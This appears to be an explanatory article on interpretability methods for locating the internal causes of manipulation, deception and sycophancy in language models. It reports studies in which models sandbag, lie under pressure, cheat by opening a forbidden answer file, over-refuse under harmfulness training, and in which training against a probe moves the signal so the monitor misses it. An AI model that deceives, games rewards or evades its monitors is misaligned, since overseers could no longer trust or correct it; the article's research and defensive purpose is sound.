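# Interpretability tools for finding the internal causes of manipulative behaviour in language models

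## Manipulation, and what counts as its cause inside a model

Interpretability research studies the computations a trained AI model uses to produce its output. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them repeatedly and uses the result to choose the next piece of text. Researchers use interpretability tools to read these numbers, or to change them and see how the model's writing changes. Some have used the tools to investigate what inside a model produces flattery, lies and emotional pressure.

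People are poor judges of manipulative text, which is one reason to look inside the model. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out that much manipulation works below the reader's awareness, so the people who rate a model's answers during training may miss it or even reward it. A tool that reads the model's internals does not, in principle, depend on those ratings, but someone still has to decide what it should look for. Most studies have looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception or persuasion in general, and their findings may not hold for manipulation.

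### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a saver asks a bank's chatbot to compare a steady fund with a risky one. The chatbot recommends the risky fund and falsely claims that it closes to new investors at midnight. The saver, who had planned to decide the next day, moves the money that evening.

El-Sayed and colleagues sort influence into three forms. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of physical harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action while leaving the person able, at least in theory, to resist. It includes rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception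 is manipulation that instils a false belief.

The invented deadline is manipulation because it gives the saver less time to think and no reason to prefer the risky fund. It is also deception, but a chatbot could manipulate the saver without saying anything false, by harping on a real deadline until the saver panicked. If the chatbot had set out both funds' charges, past returns and odds of loss, and then argued for the risky one, that would have been rational persuasion, even if the saver later lost money. A threat to freeze the account would have been closer to coercion, which leaves a person's reasoning intact but removes the acceptable alternatives.

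El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Because one conversation can contain both, a single verdict on the whole conversation is crude, and researchers often count manipulative cues instead. These are recognisable tactics in the text, such as an appeal to guilt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covers eight such cues, including a false sense of urgency or scarcity.

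Both papers separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On their account, manipulation always harms the process, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to deliberate. Whether it also harms the person's interests depends on whether it works and what it leads to. If the risky fund doubles in value, the saver is not harmed financially, but the chatbot still partly made the decision for them. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm, as when someone is given good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal but doesn't know about the child's allergy.

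Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, or how often a model's replies contain manipulative cues, as a proxy for harm in the process. Their proxy for harm in the outcome is efficacy, or how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to the model. They call it "persuasive" efficacy because people may also have responded to good arguments in the same conversation. The two measurements did not reliably rise and fall together.

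### What a model could contain

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on one definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Interpretability researchers need to know where to look for each one.

A training set-up creates an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward the system receives. For example, a bank that rewarded its chatbot for sales would create an incentive to invent deadlines, and an auditor could establish this without examining the model's internals. The trained model might never act on the incentive, perhaps because it had too little training data. A model trained without the incentive might still have learned to invent deadlines by imitating advertisements.

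Intent is a better candidate. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One test they review requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. A model's internal numbers might encode this foresight. For example, just before the chatbot writes the deadline, they might encode that the saver will act faster. Carroll and colleagues suggest interpretability as a promising way to check, because a language model's picture of the world is implicit and nobody can look it up directly. They also warn that a model may organise the world in concepts unlike human ones, in which case people might not recognise its planning to influence someone as planning.

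Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, so it is mostly a fact about the saver. A model could at most contain an estimate of what the saver knows. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation by an objective that the system hides from the user, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases. One such case seems to be a saver who recognises a hard sell and hurries anyway, which the definition based on weakened reasoning still covers.

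Harm occurs outside the model. Carroll and colleagues cite one definition that counts an action as harmful overall if the person would have been better off without it. For the saver, that depends on when they need the money and on how markets perform.

A more modest target than any of these is an internal state that leads to the tactic, whether or not there is a plan behind it. A search for that state can leave the question of intent open. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to dialogue, defining manipulative strategies as "intentional or emergent" and looking at their effect on users.

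### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the conversation it starts with a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list that the model holds at one layer for one token is an activation, written *h*. A layer does not replace the list. It computes an update, partly from the activations of earlier tokens, and adds it:

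*h* after the layer = *h* before the layer + the layer's update

This running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which makes it a convenient place to measure or intervene. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The chatbot writes its deadline one token at a time, so whatever caused it to write "midnight" was present before that word appeared.

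A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to a single concept. El-Sayed and colleagues note that one artificial neuron can respond to several concepts, and that a layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers therefore look for a direction, *v*, which is a list of numbers of the same length as *h* that stands for a concept or tendency. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products gives *h · v*, which measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. Adding λ*v* to *h* pushes the activation along the direction, and λ sets how far. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy, but not manipulation, among the properties that such directions can influence.

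### The chain from prompt to reader

The parts now fit into one causal chain:

prompt and training → internal state → text → change in the reader

Training sets the model's weights, the constants each layer uses in its calculations. The prompt supplies the input tokens. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that the user normally does not see. The weights and tokens determine the activations, which determine how likely each next token is. The finished text may or may not influence the person who reads it. In a conversation, this process repeats at every turn, because the user's reply becomes part of the next prompt.

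An internal state is therefore always an intermediate cause. Calling it a cause of the invented deadline means that a different state would have led to different text, with the prompt and the weights held fixed. Several earlier causes can produce the same state. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model two kinds of system prompt, one telling it to use particular manipulative cues and one giving it only a covert goal. Both could in principle lead to a false deadline, but whether they do so through the same internal state has to be checked by experiment. A tool tested only on a model told to manipulate may fail on one that adopts the tactic without being told to.

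### Four claims about a signal

Suppose researchers find a signal in the chatbot, such as the value of *h · v* for some direction *v*, and connect it with false deadlines. That finding could lead to at least four different claims, which are easy to confuse in papers and press reports.

| Claim | In the saver's case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A signal accompanies manipulative text | The signal is high when the chatbot invents a deadline and low when it does not | Accurate prediction on new replies, matched for topic and tone |
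| Changing the signal changes the text | Turning the signal down makes invented deadlines rarer | An intervention on the activations, compared with an equally large change in an unrelated direction |
| The signal is what normally produces the text | In ordinary use, the deadline appears because the signal is high | Tests of removal and transplantation, and a check that the unaltered model takes the same route |
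| The text changes people | Savers who read the deadline move more money than savers who do not | A randomised comparison with real people |

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues for tying interpretability claims to causal inference and explains why evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Its worked example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, and the same reasoning applies directly to false deadlines.

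Let *y* = 1 when a reply contains an invented deadline. A signal accompanies the behaviour if knowing the activation *h* improves the prediction of *y*: p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*). Researchers can then say that they can decode the behaviour from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the model may drive both the signal and the behaviour. In the saver's case, the signal might track talk of risk, a salesman's tone or the mention of a date. Testing replies with genuine deadlines would help rule out the last. A signal measured after the word "midnight" may only reflect text that the model has already written.

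Interventions test whether changing an activation changes the model's output. Joshi and colleagues write the comparison as p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) against p(*y*), where "do" means overwriting the activation *h* with a chosen value *h̃* and letting the rest of the computation run. If the model then invents fewer deadlines, the intervention changed the text under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which a classifier read a concept accurately from the activations, yet pushing along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* adds that the effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model's architecture, and that a push may damage coherence or set off a correlated feature. Incoherent text would also contain fewer invented deadlines, so a drop in their number does not by itself show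 that the intervention targeted manipulation.

Most people who speak of an internal cause mean that a signal normally produces the text, a claim that is much harder to establish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) splits this claim into necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the component, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own. The usual test of sufficiency is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, two prompts might differ only in whether the bank earns a commission on the risky fund, and only the commission prompt might lead to a false deadline. Researchers then rerun the other prompt with one activation copied from the commission run. If the false deadline now appears, that activation was enough to produce it in this setting.

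A patching result is not final, though some accounts treat it that way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims", which is too strong for at least three reasons.

- Components interact. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect patching measures for one component also contains its interactions with others. In a well-studied part of GPT-2, an early language model, some components whose importance depended on the state of others went undetected, and some looked more important than they were. This also undercuts the reading in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which takes an effect near zero to mean that a component lies off the causal path.
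- A different edit can have the same effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims, recount an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the supposedly correct direction produced the expected behaviour, and activating a direction at right angles to it did so too. The result could not single out either one.
- The edit may open a route that the model does not ordinarily use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) draws the consequence that a successful intervention need not recover the model's natural computation. Anyone can move a parked car by pushing it, and learn nothing about the engine.

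Removal tests have a similar weakness. If two routes can each produce the deadline, the model still produces it after one is deleted, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the deleted route played no part.

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions under which a patching result supports a causal claim: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the behavioural measure captures the property of interest. The last assumption is a particular concern with manipulation, because a chatbot that stops inventing deadlines and starts appealing to guilt would pass a test that counts only invented deadlines. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, but they picked the papers by hand and do not estimate how common the omission is.

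None of this establishes what happened in one particular conversation. Whether this saver would have seen no deadline if the signal had been lower is a counterfactual question, which an average over many prompts does not answer. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

Work on activations cannot show whether the text changes people. The finance task of Akbulut and colleagues tested this in a setting close to the saver's case. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between a low-risk and a high-risk fund, then either talked to a model that argued for one of the funds or read cards that favoured one, and then divided the sum again. They could also stake part of a real bonus on their choice. Participants were randomly assigned to the model or the cards, so a difference between the groups reflects the conversation. However, it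 does not isolate the effect of a false deadline. The researchers counted cues only in their conversations about public policy, so the finance results also do not show how often the model used false urgency.

Simpler studies measure other things. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, include false urgency among fifteen manipulation strategies and consumer advice among their scenarios. They report a correlation of about −0.89 between manipulation scores and the user's resistance, after averaging each model's dialogues within each type of scenario. The "user" was the language model GPT-4o, and a version of the same model served as judge. Shi and colleagues recruited 34 people but asked whether they noticed manipulation, and a person may notice a tactic and still yield to it. To show that the deadline itself influences savers, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the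 same recommendation with and without it. They could link that effect to a signal inside the chatbot only by varying the signal while people are talking to the chatbot.

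## Linear probes that detect persuasion and deception

A linear probe is the usual tool for testing whether some signal inside the chatbot predicts its false deadlines. It is a simple classifier that takes an activation *h* and returns a label, such as "false deadline" or "no false deadline". Researchers have trained probes to detect successful persuasion, rhetorical strategy and several kinds of lying, and have used similar signals to train models to be less sycophantic. None of them set out to separate manipulation from rational persuasion.

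### How researchers train and apply a probe

Training starts with labelled text. Suppose researchers have 200 of the chatbot's replies, half of them with an invented deadline. They run each reply through a language model, record the activation at one layer and one token, and store it with its label. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the probe learns. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, write the probe as

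*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* contains one row of weights for each label. A label's score is the dot product of its row and *h*, plus a constant from *b*. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two labels, the probabilities depend on *h · v* plus a constant, where *v* is the difference between the two rows of *W*. Training a two-label probe therefore means looking for the direction that best separates the two sets of examples.

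For each example, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows quickly as *p* falls. The procedure adjusts *W* and *b* slightly to lower the average penalty, then repeats. An activation often contains thousands of numbers, and there may be only hundreds of examples, so a linear probe can almost always fit its training set perfectly. Researchers therefore test it on replies kept out of training.

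Researchers can apply the finished probe at the end of a conversation, after every turn or at every token. Each activation draws on the tokens before it, so a score at the end of turn 5 reflects turns 1 to 5, and a series of scores shows where the signal rises or falls. This adds little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Prompting a language model with the same question would take a new run for every turn or token.

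Most papers grade probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, which some call AUC). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reply with the behaviour than to a randomly chosen reply without it. A perfect probe reaches 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the two replies in the wrong order. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it does not show how many false alarms a probe would raise in use.

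### What persuasion probes pick up

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probes on a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 per label, by playing both a persuader and the person being persuaded. One probe predicted whether the persuasion succeeded. Another predicted whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Five more predicted the personality of the person being persuaded, with mixed results.

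The team tested the probes on two datasets of conversations. In PersuasionforGood, one human volunteer tries to persuade another to donate to charity over about 20 turns, and the label is whether the second volunteer decided to donate. DailyPersuasion contains shorter conversations between GPT-powered agents, labelled by GPT-4. Persuasion succeeded in most conversations in both datasets, so the team used GPT-4.1 to generate more failures. As a result, a probe could get some of the PersuasionforGood labels right just by distinguishing machine-written text from human text.

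On the synthetic conversations, the success probe did poorly for most of the dialogue, then reached an AUROC of 1 on the second-to-last turn. On the human conversations, it did best at turns 8, 10 and 12, where the person being persuaded usually said whether they would donate. Later turns made the prediction worse. When the team asked Llama-3.2-3B directly whether the persuasion had worked, it did best at nearly the same points.

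The probe thus seems to respond mainly when someone announces a decision. In the saver's case, its score would probably jump when the saver typed "fine, I'll move the money now", not when the chatbot invented the deadline. An analyst could use such a probe to find the turning points in thousands of conversations, but would still have to work out what persuaded each person.

The probe also scored friendly goodbyes as successful persuasion. In one conversation, the person refused to donate, saying that they chose their own charities, and the score fell sharply. It rose again over the last two turns, when the conversation closed with "Have a nice day!". A probe for manipulation with the same fault would flag polite service as manipulative.

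The strategy labels were less reliable still. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on them with a Cohen's κ of 0.33. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the three strategies were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a κ of 0.33 would mean that the two gave the same label only about 55% of the time. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore gave up on scoring the strategy probe against human labels. Instead, they compared the probe's average mix of strategies at each turn with the mix reported by GPT-4.1-Nano. The probe's mix was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than the mix Llama gave when prompted. This is weak support for the probe, because two methods can agree on the average mix and disagree about most individual conversations, and GPT-4.1-Nano may itself have labelled greetings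 as emotional appeals.

There is a deeper limit on what these probes can show about causes. Llama-3.2-3B did not write any of the conversations. People wrote most of one collection and GPT models wrote the other, while Llama only read them. The causal order was:

writer's internal state → text → Llama's activations → probe score

The probe scores text that has already been written, so the activations it reads cannot have produced that text. Used this way, a probe is a text classifier, possibly a good one, that runs on a language model's activations. Jaipersaud and colleagues acknowledge that they used a stand-in model for convenience, and they expect the method to be most useful when it runs on the model doing the persuading.

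To look for a cause, researchers have to probe the model that wrote the reply, at tokens before the tactic appears. They can do this afterwards, because running the model on the same prompt and reply repeats essentially the same computation. But if they leave out the bank's system prompt, the activations change, and the part of the computation that led to the deadline may be missing.

### Deception probes and how far they transfer

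Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested probes on a model's own deceptive replies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. To train a probe, the researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then feed in a simple factual statement as though the model had written it. The probe learns to distinguish between the two instructions. Both conditions use the same statement, so the probe cannot rely on its wording. Natarajan and colleagues also discard the last five tokens, so the recording ends before the part that makes the statement true or false.

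A probe trained on such simple material still has to detect deception in replies that a model writes itself. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation) and hiding insider trading, which is surprising for a probe trained on plain facts. However, the same probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not yet consider such probes robust.

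Several tests from 2026 bear out that caution. Natarajan and colleagues trained the generic honest-or-deceptive probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and applied it to ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, and the range was enormous:

- On a game in which the prompt tells the model outright to lie, the probe scored 0.984.
- On a sandbagging dataset it scored 0.518, hardly better than chance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who worked with a Llama model, had found more than 0.96 on sandbagging.
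- On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know, it scored 0.374. Honest replies usually got higher deception scores than lies did.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did far better, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Each dataset therefore contains some difference between honest and deceptive replies that a linear probe can detect, but the difference varies between datasets. Part of it may be unrelated to deception, such as phrasing that happens to accompany the lies in one dataset.

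Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out which choices most affected performance. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation, while the layer, the factual statements and the tokens each accounted for less than 3%. In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model asserts. The result is also consistent with the probes detecting traces of the instruction itself. In that case, they could miss deception by a chatbot that nobody had told to deceive, which is the case a bank's auditor would worry about most.

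In one of their examples, the prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing who should protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. When the model answers truthfully, the generic probe marks the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lying correctly marks it as honest. The researchers suspect that the generic probe reacts to departures from the role, so it marks the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The generic probe also wrongly flagged fiction as deceptive.

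Using the best specialised probe for each dataset, such as one for concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. But the team chose each probe after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Manipulation may well be as varied as deception. A probe trained on false urgency could easily miss an appeal to guilt, so catching both would probably require training and testing a probe for each.

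Two other 2026 papers report better transfer. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to separate lies from honest answers in one subject (geography, science or history) also worked on the other two. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer and reached 1 in the middle layers. However, the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The high score at every layer fits that explanation, since the earliest layers represent little more than the words themselves. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on eight changes of writing style. Probes trained in the standard way were fragile, but adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. Kumar attributes the fragility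 to narrow training data, and the evidence supports this for changes of style. Transfer from one kind of deception to another is harder, and training on varied styles may not be enough to achieve it.

### Most alarms about rare behaviour are false

Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and that one reply in 1,000 is manipulative. A bank that runs the probe on a million replies would see roughly this:

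| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All replies | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are correct, or about 9%. On a test set in which half the replies are manipulative, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. The difference comes from the share of replies that are innocent, since the probe and its AUROC are the same in both cases. For half of the bank's alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

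The probe could still be useful as a filter. It would cut a million replies to about 11,000 for a slower check, and those would contain 95% of the manipulative ones. Using the probe alone to block replies would be dangerous, because it would block about ten harmless replies for each manipulative one. These figures also depend on the error rates holding in ordinary traffic, and the false alarms on fiction and on truthful spokespeople suggest that they may not.

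A probe also has to reveal something that reading the reply does not. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, describes a probe that detected cheating on a task almost perfectly, but the cheating consisted of copying a value from the prompt, which a simple text search could also find. An appeal to guilt is similarly visible in the text. A false deadline is a better case for a probe, because "the fund closes at midnight" reads the same whether it is true or false. Evidence that the model represents the claim as false would give an auditor information that is missing from the text.

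### Training a model against its own probe

Probes can catch bad replies after a model has written them, and they can also be used to train the model to stop writing them. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, described an early version of this training in *Features as Rewards*, which used probe scores as rewards to reduce factual errors by Gemma 3 12B. The error rate fell by 58%, but only about 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections while the model wrote.

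In November 2026 the company published a broader study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It describes how internal signals can be used to penalise a model for producing something unwanted, such as a harmful answer, or for relying on something when it makes a choice, even if it may still represent that thing internally.

Their clearest experiment on output concerned cheating. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the prompt told it not to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary training rewarded only correct solutions. Within ten updates the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time. The researchers then changed the reward to

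new reward = task reward − *c* × probe score

where *c* sets the size of the penalty, and the score reflects the strongest sign of cheating in an attempt, relative to other attempts. Opening the file nearly disappeared, and the model solved 96–98% of the problems honestly. Discarding every attempt in which the model opened the file worked in only one of three runs. The effect also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which had played no part in training.

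Sycophancy was harder to explain. Fel and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B, an open model, factual multiple-choice questions, objected to its answers, and measured how often it changed them. This rate shows how easily the model gives way under pressure, but doesn't cover flattery or any effect on the user. It rises during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. Yet a language model acting as judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs. One suspected reason for the rise is that a large model wrote most of the preferred replies and a much smaller one wrote the rejected ones. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic in conversation as the smaller one, and the model being trained may learn the general difference between the two even when no single reply looks sycophantic.

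With so little to find in individual replies, filtering the data had only a small effect. Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward did no better than making training weaker overall, since sycophancy fell only as the benefits of training fell with it. What did work was a penalty on reliance. Let *s* be the margin by which the model favours the preferred reply, and *v* the sycophancy direction, which the researchers calculated as a difference between average activations. They penalised the square of

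(∇*s · v*)(*h · v*)

The first factor measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved a little along *v*. The second measures how far the activation already lies along *v*. A large product means the model's preference depends partly on sycophancy. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept almost all its gains on other benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

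The direction that made this possible was a poor detector of sycophancy in ordinary text. In replies the judge marked as sycophantic, its top-activating tokens looked much like those of random directions. When a language model described these tokens without being told their source, it mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. A direction can evidently be useful for changing a behaviour even if it detects that behaviour poorly.

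Many researchers distrust training a model to lower a probe's score, because it may ruin the probe as a detector. The training is meant to lower the score by changing what the model writes. But it can also lower the score by changing the activations behind the same text, so the behaviour continues and the probe no longer detects it. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, a report for TIME, Booth describes training on internal signals as taboo among some researchers for this reason.

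Fel and colleagues found that the damage depends largely on how the score enters training. If the training algorithm can trace the score back through the activations, it can adjust the weights directly to change those activations in ways the probe doesn't detect. If it treats the score as a plain number attached to a finished reply, training mainly changes the choice of words. Researchers can also compute the score on a frozen copy of the model, so only a change in the text can alter it.

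| Behaviour and measure | How the signal entered training | Original detector, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | Traced back through the activations | 0.98 → 0.57 |
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | Score used only as a reward | 0.98 → 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | Traced back through the activations | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | Score used only as a reward | 0.87 → 0.84–0.86 |
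| Giving way to objections (AUROC) | Penalty on reliance | 0.981 → 0.931 |

In the three cases with the sharpest change of method or the largest loss, a new linear probe largely restored detection, to 0.97–0.98 for the forbidden file, 0.84–0.86 for harmful answers and a perfect score for sycophancy. The information had moved to another direction. In a small artificial network, however, repeatedly finding and removing the current direction pushed the information into a form that only a nonlinear probe could detect.

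A frozen copy protects the detector but does less to protect the quality of the answers. When Fel and colleagues continued the harmfulness training for longer, the model began to produce long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were unhelpful. It is also uncertain whether the results hold for larger models, since Booth puts the tested models at roughly 1/300th the size of the largest systems. Booth also notes that Goodfire earns money by renting its interpretability tools to other AI companies.

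The reassuring results from refitted probes also depend on which text the researchers used. For the forbidden file and for harmful answers, they ran existing texts, which the trained model had not written, through that model and checked the detectors on the new activations. If training had taught the bank's chatbot a new way to hurry savers, the old labelled replies would contain no example of it, so a probe refitted on them could score well and still miss the new tactic.

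## What the model represents about the user

A chatbot can invent the same deadline for every saver without any information about them, but if it does so only for anxious savers, its activations must distinguish them from calm ones. The weights are the same for everyone, so a consistent difference in treatment must start with the words of each conversation and pass through the activations. The user representation is what the activations encode about the person. It may be detailed or amount to one cue, such as the phrase "I can't afford to lose this".

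Finding a representation of the user in a model's activations does not show whether or how it affects the reply. For example, the activations could encode a saver's anxiety without changing the reply at all. The model could also use the information harmlessly, by explaining the risks more slowly, or exploit the saver, by inventing a deadline it would not give a calm person. Researchers have shown that models encode traits of their users and that some of these traits affect replies. They have also trained models to single out susceptible users, but the evidence for this targeting is behavioural.

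### Reading and changing the user's traits

Much of this work builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with these traits, so they generated 13,900 by having GPT-3.5 and the Llama model play users with assigned traits.

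To read a user trait, the team added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a linear probe on the activation at the sentence's last token. They also trained "control" probes at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers, without the added sentence.

The team then used both sets of probes for activation steering. For each trait they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, with its activations pushed towards opposite ends of the trait. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which kind of user, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

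| Trait | Accuracy of reading probe | Accuracy of control probe | Success when steering with reading probe | Success when steering with control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly less accurate at reading the traits but changed the answers more reliably. Some changes went beyond tone. The model initially offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but after the researchers pushed its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. A false claim that hides an option from poorer users could do the same damage as a manipulative one, though nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was trying to influence anyone.

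Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the four readings during a chat and let users correct them. Nineteen people tried it, most of them students or researchers. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on role-played conversations. Across all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

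Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got an eight-day one after he set his status to low. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its model of them was. This matters for manipulation because a chatbot might gain trust simply by modelling users accurately. However, the study recorded what participants thought of the system and did not test whether it persuaded them of anything.

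In slides for a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asks whether the probes capture "the attributes of users or merely the attributes of their words". Her example is the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", which the probe classifies as coming from a wealthy user. A probe that had only learned to associate certain words with money might classify "my neighbour owns a Rolls-Royce" the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that their probes generally became more accurate in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes use more than the raw words. The steering results do less to answer the question, because steering towards the general topic of wealth could also make an answer more suitable for a rich user, even if the model did not represent the user as wealthy.

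### Probes on natural conversations

People rarely state their traits, so a useful probe has to work on ordinary conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compared probes trained on natural conversation with probes trained on text in which an explicit cue about the user precedes an unrelated task. The second method follows Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*. The researchers scored the probes by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1.

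Probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar text but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on those conversations. The comparison somewhat favours the natural probes, because the labels for natural conversations were the model's own answers to questions about the user. Even so, the drop is large enough to cast doubt on any probe tested only on invented users.

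Holmov and colleagues treat these answers as the model's "beliefs" about the user, whether or not they are true. They chose 13 attributes, including emotional state and trust in AI, and worked with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. After a conversation, ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives to each answer.
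2. Compress the activation *h* at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, *u* = *Ah*.
3. Give a second copy of the model the questions without the conversation, and add *Bu* to its activation.
4. Adjust *A* and *B*, leaving both copies of the model unchanged, until the second copy gives nearly the same probabilities as the first.

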